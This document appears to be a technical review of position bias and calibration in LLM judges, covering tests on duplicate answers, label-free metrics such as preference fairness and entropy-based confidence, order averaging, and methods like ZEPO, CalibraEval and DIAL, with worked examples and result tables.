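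*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparison data alone can't separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for a style of presentation, such as elaborate answers. Swapping the order doesn't help, because an answer is just as elaborate in either position. A content-free input such as "N/A" doesn't help either, because it contains no elaboration to trigger the preference.

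### Blank answers and identical answers

A content-free input to a judge can be two empty answers, two answers containing only whitespace, or the same real answer twice. Usami and colleagues calculate dark current, the share of identical pairs on which the judge names a winner, separately for real text and for empty or whitespace-only answers.

A blank answer can be used to test the pipeline, which includes the prompt template, the software that serves the model and the parser that reads its verdict. Many systems would reject an empty answer before it reached the judge, so a strange verdict on one may never matter in practice. Giving the judge two copies of a real answer tests its judging, because the text is ordinary and there is no difference to find.

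In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B named a winner on all 80 calls with blank answers and declared a tie on all 40 with identical real answers. Pooling the calls gives a dark current of 67%, which would suggest a badly biased judge, even though it named winners only when the answers were blank. The blank calls are also weak evidence because they repeated just two prompts 40 times each.

The same experiment included 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements on a checklist, shown in both orders, and pairs in which one answer met more requirements than the other:

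| Judge | Named a winner between identical real answers | Same slot won in both orders | Same answer won in both orders | Found the better answer when it met one more requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 40 | 58 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 of 40 | 32 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 40 | 5 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 94% |

Llama-3.1-8B passed the duplicate test perfectly, yet its choice between equally good answers depended almost entirely on their position. The duplicate test alone would not have revealed this.

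The main study used RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels some answers as better than others. For each of 102 tasks, judges saw two copies of the preferred answer and, separately, that answer against a rejected one of similar length. The second comparison is necessary because a judge that always ties has no dark current and is useless. The judges worked under either a neutral instruction or a strict one, which told them to name a winner only if its advantage was material. Usami and colleagues later ran two more judges on the same tasks and another on 485 new ones:

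| Judge | Instruction | Named a winner between duplicates | Chose the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |
| Qwen3.8 | neutral | 0 of 102 | 91% |
| Qwen3.8 | strict | 0 of 102 | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b | strict | 0 of 102 | 87% |
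| Qwen3.5-35B | neutral | 0 of 485 | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | strict | 0 of 485 | 80% |

To pass, a judge had to show with 95% confidence that it named a winner on fewer than 5% of duplicates and chose the preferred answer at least 75% of the time. Under the neutral instruction, gpt-oss-120b narrowly failed because it named a winner in two of 102 duplicate pairs, which puts the upper bound on its true rate at 6.0%. This doesn't show that its true rate is above 5%. With no winners, the upper bound would have been 2.9%. Under the strict instruction, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B did well on duplicates but failed because they chose the preferred answer too rarely. That instruction raised Qwen2.5-32B's number of ties from 1 to 67 in 204 comparisons.

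A judge can also do well overall but poorly in one category. Qwen3.5-35B passed both tests under the strict instruction but chose the preferred answer in only 38% of comparisons about following precise instructions.

In a separate experiment on code, Usami and colleagues avoided doubt about whether two answers were equal by writing 96 pairs of programs that looked different but gave the same output on every permitted input. They told the judges to ignore style, length and efficiency. Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3-Super declared a tie on every pair in both orders, and on every pair of exact duplicates. Judges can therefore recognise equal answers even when the text differs, at least when the programs are simple and the criterion is clear.

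### What a tie option hides

All of these prompts let the judge declare a tie, whereas contextual calibration of a pairwise judge usually reads only two labels.

Suppose a judge names a winner only when its log-odds are further from zero than some threshold, and otherwise declares a tie. On duplicates the signal is zero, so a tie shows only that the shift is smaller than the threshold. If the judge couldn't declare ties, the same shift would decide every verdict on duplicates.

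Even this threshold model doesn't fit Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour. For one slot to win in both orders, the shift must exceed the threshold, but a shift that large should also have made the judge name a winner between identical answers, which it didn't. Either the shift depends on the texts or the judge treats exact copies as a special case. Either way, its behaviour on identical answers is a poor guide to its position bias on real pairs.

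*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested duplicates without a tie option on three decision models, which return a probability for each item in a list of choices instead of writing text. Each list contained five identical copies of a correct choice and appeared in five rotations, so an unbiased model would pick each position 20% of the time. Depending on the dataset, Liquid AI's d1 picked the first copy in 97% to 98% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions did so in 76% to 98%. TypeSafe AI's Jev picked the first copy 66% of the time on lists of encyclopedia passages, but it picked the last copy 56% of the time on lists of legal articles.

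These models are different from the ones Usami and colleagues tested, so we can't attribute the contrast to the tie option alone. But the results do show that current models can strongly favor one option when they have to choose between identical texts. Jev's change of direction suggests that this preference depends on the task, the material or both, so a measurement on one prompt may not hold for another.

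A judge can lean strongly toward one option on duplicates and still give few wrong verdicts on real items. When Munot moved the one correct tool in a list from first place to tenth, the accuracy of Jev and d1 changed by at most 4 percentage points. A strong lean on duplicates is compatible with this small change if few of the real choices are close calls. For a forced-choice judge, duplicates of real answers are probably a better probe than "N/A" because they are more like its normal input. But neither Munot nor Usami and colleagues used duplicates to correct verdicts on real pairs. Li and colleagues tested a correction based on rearranged real pairs.

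## How are the four label-free metrics computed, and which of them tracked human agreement?

*Batch Calibration* corrects a judge's verdicts by subtracting the judge's average log-odds. That average can also be used to evaluate the judge, since a value far from zero indicates a strong lean toward one verdict. Zhou and colleagues compared it with three other metrics to see which best predicts a judge's agreement with people.

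### Formulas and signs

For a pairwise judge with labels A and B, the definitions are:

```
Entropy-based confidence   =  mean over real items of [ p(A) log p(A) + p(B) log p(B) ]
Context-free confidence    =  q(A) log q(A) + q(B) log q(B)
Logit-marginal calibration = −| mean over real items of [ log p(A) − log p(B) ] |
Preference fairness        = −( |1/2 − share of A verdicts| + |1/2 − share of B verdicts| ) / 2
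```

Here p is the judge's probability on a real item, and q is its probability when "N/A" replaces the material to be judged.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With two labels, it ranges from zero, when one label has all the probability, to 0.693 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms), when the split is even. Both confidence metrics are negative entropies, so they range from −0.693 for an even split to 0 for complete certainty.

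Logit-marginal calibration has a best score of 0 and no lower limit. With two labels, preference fairness runs from −0.5 to 0 and equals minus the distance between the share of A verdicts and one half. Zhou and colleagues' original instruction for judging fluency scored −0.417, which means the judge chose one label in 91.7% of its verdicts. The range shrinks as labels are added. A judge that gives every text the same score on a five-point scale gets −0.32, so fairness scores from scales of different lengths aren't comparable.

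Higher calibration and fairness scores are meant to be better, but a higher score on the confidence metrics only means more certainty, and researchers disagree about whether that is a good sign.

Context-free confidence takes one extra model call per prompt and no real items, while the other three metrics need a batch of real pairs. Of those three, preference fairness needs only the verdicts, so it works on models whose interfaces don't expose token probabilities. But it is noisy in small samples. On 100 independent pairs, an unbiased judge would typically deviate from an even split by about 4 percentage points by chance, so a fairness score of −0.03 on such a sample is no evidence of bias.

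### Two judges that the metrics rank differently

Calibration and fairness both look for a lean towards one label, but they can disagree completely. Take two small judges, one with five pairs and the other with four:

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.8 | 5, 1, −1, −1 |
| Average log-odds | 0 | 1 |
| Logit-marginal calibration | 0 | −1 |
| Share of A verdicts | 80% | 50% |
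| Preference fairness | −0.30 | 0 |
| Mean entropy (nats) | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Entropy-based confidence | −0.67 | −0.45 |

We convert each log-odds value to a probability and compute the entropy from it. For Judge 1, log-odds of 0.2 give A a probability of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.688, while log-odds of −0.8 give a probability of 0.31 and an entropy of 0.619. The mean entropy is (4 × 0.688 + 0.619) / 5 = 0.67. For Judge 2, log-odds of 5 give a probability of 0.993 and an entropy of 0.040, and the other three pairs each have an entropy of 0.582. The mean entropy is 0.45.

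Judge 1 has perfect calibration because one fairly clear B verdict cancels four weak A verdicts. Judge 2 has perfect fairness because every verdict counts equally, however large its log-odds. Calibration checks whether the mean of the log-odds is zero, and fairness checks whether the median is. They agree when the log-odds are spread symmetrically around their mean, but a few extreme items can make them disagree.

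Correcting the mean can therefore unbalance the verdicts. Judge 2's log-odds average 1, and subtracting that from each leaves 4, 0, −2 and −2, so two As and two Bs become one A, one tie and two Bs.

The calibration score also depends on the scale of the judge's log-odds. If a new wording doubled all of Judge 2's log-odds, its calibration would fall from −1 to −2, but its verdicts and fairness would stay the same.

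We can't tell from these numbers which judge is more accurate. If people preferred A in the first four of Judge 1's pairs and B in the fifth, Judge 1 would be right every time despite its poor fairness score. Fairness is a sensible target only if the order of the texts is random.

### What context-free confidence measures

With two labels, q(B) is 1 − q(A), so context-free confidence depends on a single number:

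| q(A) on "N/A" | Context-free confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.38 or 0.62 | −0.66 |
| 0.31 or 0.69 | −0.62 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | −0.20 |

The score rises as q(A) moves away from one half in either direction, so it measures how strongly the prompt template biases the judge towards a label, not how certain the judge is on real items. A judge that gives both labels equal probability on "N/A" but gives its preferred label 0.99 on every real pair has the lowest possible context-free confidence, −0.69, and an entropy-based confidence of −0.06, close to the maximum.

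The metric comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, who used it to choose labelled examples for a prompt. They put "N/A" in square brackets where the test item belongs and compute the entropy of the label probabilities. They leave out the minus sign and call the result fairness, so their fairest prompt is the one with the lowest context-free confidence. (Preference fairness is a different quantity, because it counts verdicts on real items.)

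To see whether balanced prompts were also more accurate, Ma and colleagues took four labelled examples and tried every selection and order of them, which makes 64 prompts. They report a strong correlation between fairness and accuracy. Trying everything soon becomes impractical, since eight examples would already make 109,600 prompts, so they developed two shortcuts:

- T-fair-Prompting tests each example on its own and builds the prompt from the few that give the most balanced output. The most balanced example goes last, where it has the most influence.
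- G-fair-Prompting builds the prompt one example at a time. At each step it adds the example that most improves the balance of the whole prompt, and it stops when no remaining example improves it.

G-fair-Prompting usually did better. These are some of its results, with accuracies averaged over five runs:

| Task | Labels | Model | Average of all prompts | G-fair-Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
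| TREC, type of question | 6 | BLOOM 176B | 47.9 | 66.8 |
| TREC, type of question | 6 | LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 74.0 |
| AGNews, news topic | 4 | BLOOM 176B | 73.9 | 79.6 |
| AGNews, news topic | 4 | LLaMA 65B | 76.8 | 76.0 |
| SST-2, sentiment | 2 | BLOOM 176B | 92.7 | 91.2 |
| SST-2, sentiment | 2 | LLaMA 65B | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| CoLA, acceptability of a sentence | 2 | LLaMA 65B | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| CoLA, acceptability of a sentence | 2 | LLaMA 7B | 60.4 | 36.4 |

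The method raised accuracy on TREC by 3 to 19 points for all six models tested. On tasks with two labels, which are closer to pairwise judging, it helped in only 6 of 11 combinations of model and task. In the worst case, LLaMA 7B on CoLA, the balanced prompt was 24 points less accurate than the average prompt, so a balanced response to "N/A" evidently doesn't guarantee accurate answers to real questions.

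Ma and colleagues also compared choosing a balanced prompt with correcting an unbalanced one. On TREC with BLOOM, contextual calibration raised the average prompt's accuracy to 66.8%, the same as the balanced prompt chosen by G-fair-Prompting reached without correction. Using both gave 77.0%. With LLaMA 33B, the balanced prompt alone reached 80.2%, and adding the correction lowered it to 76.6%.

### The comparison on LLM judges

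Zhou and colleagues' judge prompts contain no labelled examples, so they tested the metrics by varying the instruction instead. GPT-3.5 paraphrased a judging instruction, and the same judge produced a new set of label probabilities and verdicts for each paraphrase. Zhou and colleagues could then correlate each metric with the judge's performance across the paraphrases.

Preference fairness had the strongest Spearman correlation with performance, followed by logit-marginal calibration and then the two confidence metrics. Zhou and colleagues concluded that neither confidence metric is a good target for choosing an instruction.

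Ma and colleagues' argument implies that high context-free confidence is bad, so if it applied to judges, the correlation with human agreement would be negative. A strong negative correlation would be as useful as a strong positive one, because a user could pick the instruction with the lowest score.

Part of fairness's success is arithmetic. Suppose people prefer the text in slot A in half of the pairs, and a judge picks A in 90% of them. Even if the judge is right about every pair in which A is better, it can be right about only 10% more, so its accuracy can't exceed 60%. More generally, under this assumption:

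accuracy ≤ 1 + preference fairness

A judge using the fluency instruction that scored −0.417 could therefore agree with people on at most 58.3% of such pairs. The other three metrics don't set a comparable limit on agreement. But a good fairness score doesn't ensure good accuracy, because flipping a coin or always picking the worse text would also give a score near zero.

Another likely reason is that fairness depends on the size of the shift relative to the evidence. Suppose three judges see the same six pairs, with signals of 0.1, 0.5, 1, −0.1, −0.5 and −1, and the better text is always the one the signal favours. If "N/A" has a signal of zero, the metrics come out as follows:

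| | Scale 4, shift 0.8 | Scale 1, shift 0.8 | Scale 1, shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based confidence | −0.36 | −0.59 | −0.21 |
| Context-free confidence | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.19 |
| Logit-marginal calibration | −0.8 | −0.8 | −3 |
| Preference fairness | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.50 |
| Correct verdicts | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Only fairness puts the three judges in the right order. Calibration and context-free confidence measure only the shift, so they can't distinguish the first two judges, even though the first judge's evidence is strong enough to overcome the shift on one more pair. Entropy-based confidence is highest for the worst judge, which always answers A with very high confidence. The example is artificial, but it reproduces the pattern Zhou and colleagues found, including the weak performance of confidence.

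The paper's evidence is narrow, however. It tested only two judges, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, which were small even in 2024, and the number of instructions was modest. Its prompt search generates five paraphrases in each of five rounds. That search is also based on the fairness metric, so an independent test of fairness would be more convincing.

The correlation is also across instructions, with the judge held fixed. It suggests that a user choosing among several wordings for Llama-3 8B should prefer one with evenly split verdicts. We can't infer from it whether the fairer of two different models is the better judge. We also can't infer whether a judge is more often right on the pairs where it is more confident, because a metric averaged over a whole dataset gives no information about individual pairs.

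Newer work on judges bears on confidence only indirectly. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rate the same material repeatedly and compared the ratings with human ones. It concludes that a judge's ratings can be very stable and still show only limited agreement with people's. Stability is closely related to confidence when a judge samples its answers. Regardless of which text is better, a two-label judge that gives one label a probability of 0.95 returns the same verdict twice in a row about 90% of the time, and one that gives each label a probability of 0.5 does so half the time.

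### Related tests on classification

Two of the four metrics have close relatives in earlier work on choosing prompts, where other researchers tested them on more models and tasks. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, wanted to find a good order for the labelled examples in a prompt. They noticed that most bad orders led to very uneven predictions, and proposed two scores:

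- Global entropy is the entropy of the shares of predictions that each label receives. With two labels it ranks prompts exactly as preference fairness does, because both depend only on how far the shares are from one half.
- Local entropy is the average entropy of the label probabilities on individual items. It is entropy-based confidence with the sign reversed, so choosing the highest local entropy means choosing the least confident prompt.

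Lu and colleagues preferred less confident prompts because they thought a model that is overconfident on every input was probably not working properly. They had the model generate unlabelled text similar to the examples, computed local and global entropy on it, and used these scores to rank up to 24 orders of the examples. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on SST-2, choosing orders by local entropy raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 76.7%, and choosing them by global entropy raised it to 81.8%. The best orders reached 86.1%. Across 11 datasets and the five models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, global entropy did better than local entropy in 43 of 55 comparisons. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the balance of verdicts is more informative than confidence.

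*Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a test closer to the one on judges, because its prompts contained no labelled examples and differed in wording. The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of 13 datasets and used ten models with 1.3 to 66 billion parameters. They give detailed results for the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model and found largely the same pattern in the others.

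Global entropy did well when the correct labels were evenly distributed and poorly when they were not. On average, the prompt it chose had 87.8% of the best prompt's F1 score, the highest result among the existing methods. Its weakness on uneven data would matter for a judge that rates material like HelpSteer2, where high scores really are more common.

Prompts selected by local entropy were worse than the average prompt, which contradicts Lu and colleagues' results. The difference between rewording prompts and reordering examples probably doesn't explain this, since Yang and colleagues report a similar overall trend when they reordered examples. Lu and colleagues measured entropy on text generated by the model, while Yang and colleagues used real test items, but it is unclear whether this accounts for the contradiction.

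A better approach may be to combine balance and confidence. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) does this with mutual information, which measures how much a model's predictions depend on the item in front of it:

mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Mutual information is high when the model is confident on individual items but doesn't pick the same label every time. A judge that gives A a probability of 0.95 on every pair has a mutual information of zero, because its output never changes. If it gave 0.95 to A on half of the pairs and to B on the other half, its mutual information would be 0.49 nats, although its entropy-based confidence would be the same. In the earlier example, Judge 1 scores 0.02 and Judge 2 scores 0.24, because Judge 1's probabilities hardly vary.

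In Yang and colleagues' tests, mutual information was the best existing method on datasets with uneven labels. A variant that combines global entropy with confidence and chooses a prompt for each item reached 95.0% of the best prompt's F1 score, averaged over all 13 datasets.

Yang and colleagues then removed the models' label bias by dividing each label's probability by its average over the real items, much as *Batch Calibration* does. They used the corrected probabilities both to choose the prompt and to answer the questions. Average confidence, as Zhou and colleagues define it, then became one of the two best ways to choose a prompt. This fits the simple model of a judge, because once the shift is gone, confidence mostly reflects the evidence. Zhou and colleagues correlated confidence with performance on uncorrected judges, so confidence could still be a better guide after a correction.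 However, the correction has to apply to the answers as well, because performance consistently fell when Yang and colleagues used the corrected probabilities only to choose the prompt.

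## Does favouring one position lower agreement in pairwise judging?

Strongly favouring one position lowers a judge's agreement with people, partly for arithmetic reasons. A mild preference lowers it very little, and removing a preference doesn't make a poor judge good.

### When an even split is the right target

If a coin flip decides which of two texts goes into slot A, a judge that is always right will pick A about half the time in a large sample, whatever the texts are. Zhou and colleagues therefore use an equal split between A and B as the target for preference fairness.

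The target is wrong when the better answer always appears in the same position. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that CALM, a benchmark for testing judges' biases, always shows the better answer first. On such data, a perfect judge gets the worst possible fairness score, −0.5, while a judge that always answers A without reading anything gets every item right. Lukassen et al. put the better answer second in half of the items before using the data.

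RewardBench's original data also has every correct answer in slot A, so Norman and colleagues randomised the order. Without randomisation, Cohen's kappa would have been zero for any judge that sometimes picks B, because the judge's accuracy and the agreement expected by chance would both equal its share of A verdicts.

A similar problem arises when one system always comes first. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) compares video edits made by people with edits made by AI models. Averaged over both orders, the judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the AI edit 62.1% of the time. If the AI edit always came first, an unbiased judge with the same preferences would pick A, the first position, in 62.1% of comparisons. The win rates changed sharply with the order, so an experiment with only one order could not have separated the quality of the edits from the judge's position bias.

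### The accuracy ceiling

The limit on accuracy given earlier, 1 plus preference fairness, assumes that people prefer each slot half the time. More generally, let q be the share of pairs in which the judge picks A, and t the share in which people prefer A. The two can agree on A in no more than the smaller of q and t, and on B in no more than the smaller of 1 − q and 1 − t. Adding these gives

accuracy ≤ 1 − |q − t|

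With random order t is about 0.5, which gives the earlier limit, 1 − |q − 0.5|. Zhou and colleagues' fairness scores show how low this limit was for their hand-written instructions, and how far their prompt search raised it:

| Criterion | Fairness, original instruction | Accuracy ceiling | Fairness after the search | Accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | −0.217 | 78.3% | −0.001 | 99.9% |
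| Coherence | −0.288 | 71.2% | −0.007 | 99.3% |
| Consistency | −0.295 | 70.5% | −0.012 | 98.8% |
| Relevance | −0.363 | 63.8% | −0.0003 | 99.97% |
| Fluency | −0.417 | 58.3% | −0.018 | 98.2% |

As the example of the coin flip showed, balance is necessary for high accuracy but not sufficient.

A judge that favours slot A on some pairs and slot B on others can depend heavily on the order without favouring either slot overall. Swapping the texts reveals this. When a judge picks the same slot in both orders, at most one of the two verdicts is right. If this happens on a share s of pairs, the judge's accuracy over both orders can't exceed 1 − s/2. This ceiling is never higher than the one based on the decision rate over the same comparisons.

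*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports this test on 1,120 pairs of answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 76.2% of them, so its accuracy could not have been higher than 61.9%. Qwen3-4B was inconsistent on 44.4%, which limited its accuracy to at most 77.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3%, for a maximum accuracy of 87.4%.

### The fairness curve

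Zhou and colleagues plotted Llama-3 8B's agreement with people against its share of A verdicts, with one point for each paraphrased instruction. The points lay almost exactly on a quadratic curve, and agreement peaked when the share of A verdicts was near 0.5.

The ceiling alone would suggest a sharp peak with straight sides. The top is probably rounded because a small lean reverses only close calls, which the judge gets wrong almost as often as right. Suppose the signals are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the chance that people prefer A is 0.5 + 0.4 × signal. A judge without a lean would be right on 70% of pairs. If a shift makes it pick A in a share q of them, then

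accuracy = 0.70 − 0.8 × (q − 0.5)²

| Share of A verdicts | Accuracy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.0% | 100% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 90% |
| 78.8% | 63.4% | 71.2% |
| 91.7% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 50% |

How much agreement falls depends on how strongly the judge favours one position. In this invented example, raising that position's share of picks from 50% to 60% lowers agreement by less than one percentage point, while raising it to 91.7% lowers agreement by about 14 points.

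### Searching for a balanced prompt

Zhou and colleagues turned the curve into a search method called ZEPO, short for Zero-shot Evaluation-oriented Prompt Optimization:

1. Start with a hand-written judging instruction.
2. Have GPT-3.5 write five paraphrases of it.
3. Have the judge compare a set of unlabelled pairs with each paraphrase.
4. Compute preference fairness from the verdicts.
5. Take the fairest paraphrase as the new starting point and return to step 2, for five rounds in all.

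On SummEval, the 25 paraphrases required 60,000 verdicts in all.

To test the chosen instruction, they used a sorting algorithm to turn the judge's verdicts into a ranking and computed its Spearman correlation with human ratings. The table averages four criteria per dataset and includes a pointwise judge built on the same model:

| Judge | Dataset | Pointwise | Pairwise, original instruction | Pairwise, after the search |
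|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | News Room | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | SummEval | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | both | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3 8B | News Room | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3 8B | SummEval | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3 8B | both | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The gains are large, and only one of the 16 combinations of judge and criterion got worse. On TopicalChat, Llama-3 8B's correlation for overall quality rose from 0.14 to 0.46. But on SummEval, the search only brought the pairwise judges up to the level of simple pointwise scoring. The gains are also measured against the original instruction, which was often very skewed, so an ordinary paraphrase might have produced some of the improvement.

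### Order averaging

A more direct remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities for the same candidate. Take the close call from the start of this report, with a signal of 0.5 in favour of the first text, a scale of 1 and a shift of −0.8:

| Order | Log-odds of A | p(A) | Probability for the first text |
|---|---|---|---|
| First text in slot A | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
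| First text in slot B | −1.3 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Average | | | 0.61 |

The first text wins, as it should. If the shift is the same in both orders, the average is above 0.5 exactly when the signal favours that text, however large the shift. (In practice, the average can be close to a tie when an overconfident judge gives probabilities near 0 or 1.)

Zhou and colleagues tried both remedies on News Room with Llama-3 8B:

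| Criterion | Plain | Prompt search | Order averaging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Relevance | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Informativeness | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Fluency | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

Order averaging helped more than the search did and required only one extra call per comparison. Adding the search helped on coherence and informativeness but not on the other two criteria.

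Zhou and colleagues also applied order averaging to the paraphrased instructions for judging coherence on SummEval. The decision rates moved close to one half, yet agreement still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 depending on how the instruction was worded. Agreement can therefore be mediocre even when a judge favours neither position.

They report that a similar quadratic curve remained even after averaging verdicts over both orders, which is hard to interpret. Swapping the texts always mirrors an order-averaged verdict, so any remaining departure from an even split must reflect which texts happened to be in slot A, not a preference for a slot.

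### Cause or symptom?

The fairness curve shows a correlation across instructions, which could have two explanations. Favouring one position may reverse verdicts that would otherwise have been right. Alternatively, a badly worded instruction may give the judge little evidence, which lowers agreement and lets a position preference of the same size decide more verdicts.

Order averaging supports the first explanation because it raises agreement without changing the wording. It isn't a perfect test, since averaging two readings of a pair may also cancel some random error. Li and colleagues provide a cleaner one with CalibraEval, which shows the judge each pair in three arrangements:

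- text 1 labelled A, followed by text 2 labelled B
- the same labels, but with B printed first
- text 2 labelled A, followed by text 1 labelled B

An unbiased judge would give A the same probability in the first two arrangements, and one minus that probability in the third. Without using human labels, CalibraEval learns a curve that converts the judge's probabilities into corrected ones that satisfy these conditions as closely as possible. An extra term in the objective keeps the curve from returning 0.5 for everything.

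The curve can never give a higher raw probability a lower corrected one. It can therefore change a verdict only by moving the threshold for choosing A, so any gain in accuracy comes from removing the lean. In the table, imbalance is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the judge's accuracy on items whose correct answer is A and its accuracy on items whose correct answer is B:

| Judge | Benchmark | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
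|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench | 16.4 | 5.2 | 67.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen-14B | MT-Bench | 17.2 | 6.3 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | RewardBench | 15.0 | 6.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | RewardBench | 16.8 | 5.5 | 65.3 | 67.1 |
| Qwen-72B | RewardBench | 4.0 | 0.9 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | PreferenceBench | 3.0 | 2.8 | 85.6 | 86.0 |

Removing most of a sizeable lean towards one position raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, so the lean causes some disagreement. This is roughly the gain expected from the rounded curve. In the invented example, accuracy rises by 2 points when the share of A verdicts falls from 66.8% to 55.5%. For GPT-4o, which already had little lean, CalibraEval barely changed the consistency of the verdicts (average kappa rose from 0.781 to 0.785).

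Some evidence also supports the second explanation. The range from 0.26 to 0.43 shows that instructions differ in more than the lean they produce. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* reports that removing the position effect doesn't necessarily bring scores closer to human ones, because other biases remain.

Comparisons between models point the same way. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of A verdicts was from one half when it saw every MT-Bench pair in both orders. These are six of their 21 judges:

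| Judge | Distance from an even split | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.447 | 0.603 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 0.376 | 0.372 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 | 0.486 | 0.545 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.406 | 0.289 |

Across all 21 judges, the Spearman correlation between positional balance and kappa on MT-Bench is only 0.15. GPT-5.4-mini was well balanced between positions but had the lowest kappa, while DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-largest preference for one position and the third-highest kappa.

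The correlation between balance on MT-Bench and kappa on JudgeBench is much higher, about 0.61. A lean towards one position on MT-Bench can't directly cause errors on JudgeBench. More likely, stronger models tend both to lean less and to do better on JudgeBench's difficult questions. Differences in balance between models therefore seem partly to reflect general ability.

### Modelling the lean

When ranking several systems, a researcher can estimate each judge's position preference along with the systems' quality, as *DIAL* does. If judges see some pairs in both orders and the comparisons link all the systems, the order effect can be separated from the quality scores. The researchers collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges on Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. In one test, they kept the five judges most sensitive to order and showed them only 5% of the pairs in both orders.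 Adding eight artificial judges that chose the first answer 90% of the time made a method that ignored order much worse at predicting held-out human preferences, but *DIAL*'s predictions stayed stable.

Removing the order effects still left some disagreement with people, so *DIAL* has a second stage that uses a small number of human comparisons. In a simulation where the judges' shared ranking matched the human one, *DIAL* reached a Kendall correlation (another measure of rank agreement) of 0.98 with the true ranking using 200 or fewer human comparisons. The human comparisons alone gave 0.75.

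The match is worse on real data. For Chatbot Arena's non-English prompts, a statistical test rejected the judges' shared ranking as a description of human preferences in every data split where it could be run with the full set of labels. Refitting the ranking on non-English prompts removed the mismatch. The mismatch came from the prompts' language, so correcting for position would not have revealed it.

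Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *OSCAR* that order averaging removes the direction of a judge's position preference but also makes the judge look less sensitive to quality. When the two answers are close in quality, averaging multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D², where D is the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of choosing the second. For a judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the factor is 0.36. In the worked example above, the log-odds shrank from 0.50 to 0.43.

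The shrinkage doesn't change which text wins a pair, but it matters if a researcher drops or down-weights judges that seem insensitive. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity when position was left out of the model and 15th when it was included. Including position can't help with some judges. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs, which leaves almost no information about quality to recover.

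Accounting for the judges' position preference reduced the error in predicting their verdicts by 14% to 23% on four datasets. On MT-Bench, it also moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 to first place, in line with 1,689 human votes, but it reduced the error in predicting those votes by only about 1.5%.

### Do current judges still lean enough to matter?

Most recent judges don't strongly favour one position on standard chatbot benchmarks. Of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, 13 were within 0.05 of an even split between positions, which would allow a maximum accuracy of 95% or higher. Their accuracy was between 79% and 85%, so something other than position explains most of their errors.

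Lukassen and colleagues tested newer models. They counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers, and subtracted the number that changed when they resent the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 in 100 for five LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the two older judges in the study, it was 37 in 100 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 21 in 100 (GPT-4o).

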